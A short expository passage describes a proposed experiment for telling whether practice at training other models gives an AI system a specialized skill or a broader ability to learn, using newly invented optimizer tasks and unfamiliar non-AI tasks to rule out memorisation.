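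Researchers could look for several of these results in one experiment. They would give an AI system two unfamiliar tasks, one involving a newly invented optimizer and the other outside AI research, and record how its results improved with each attempt. They would then give the system extensive practice at training other models and repeat the test with a different new optimizer and another unfamiliar task outside AI research. Faster learning on only the optimizer task would suggest that the practice had built a specialized skill, while faster learning on both would suggest that it had improved the system's ability to learn more generally. The tasks would have to be new each time, because a system that had read about them could appear to learn quickly when it was only remembering.
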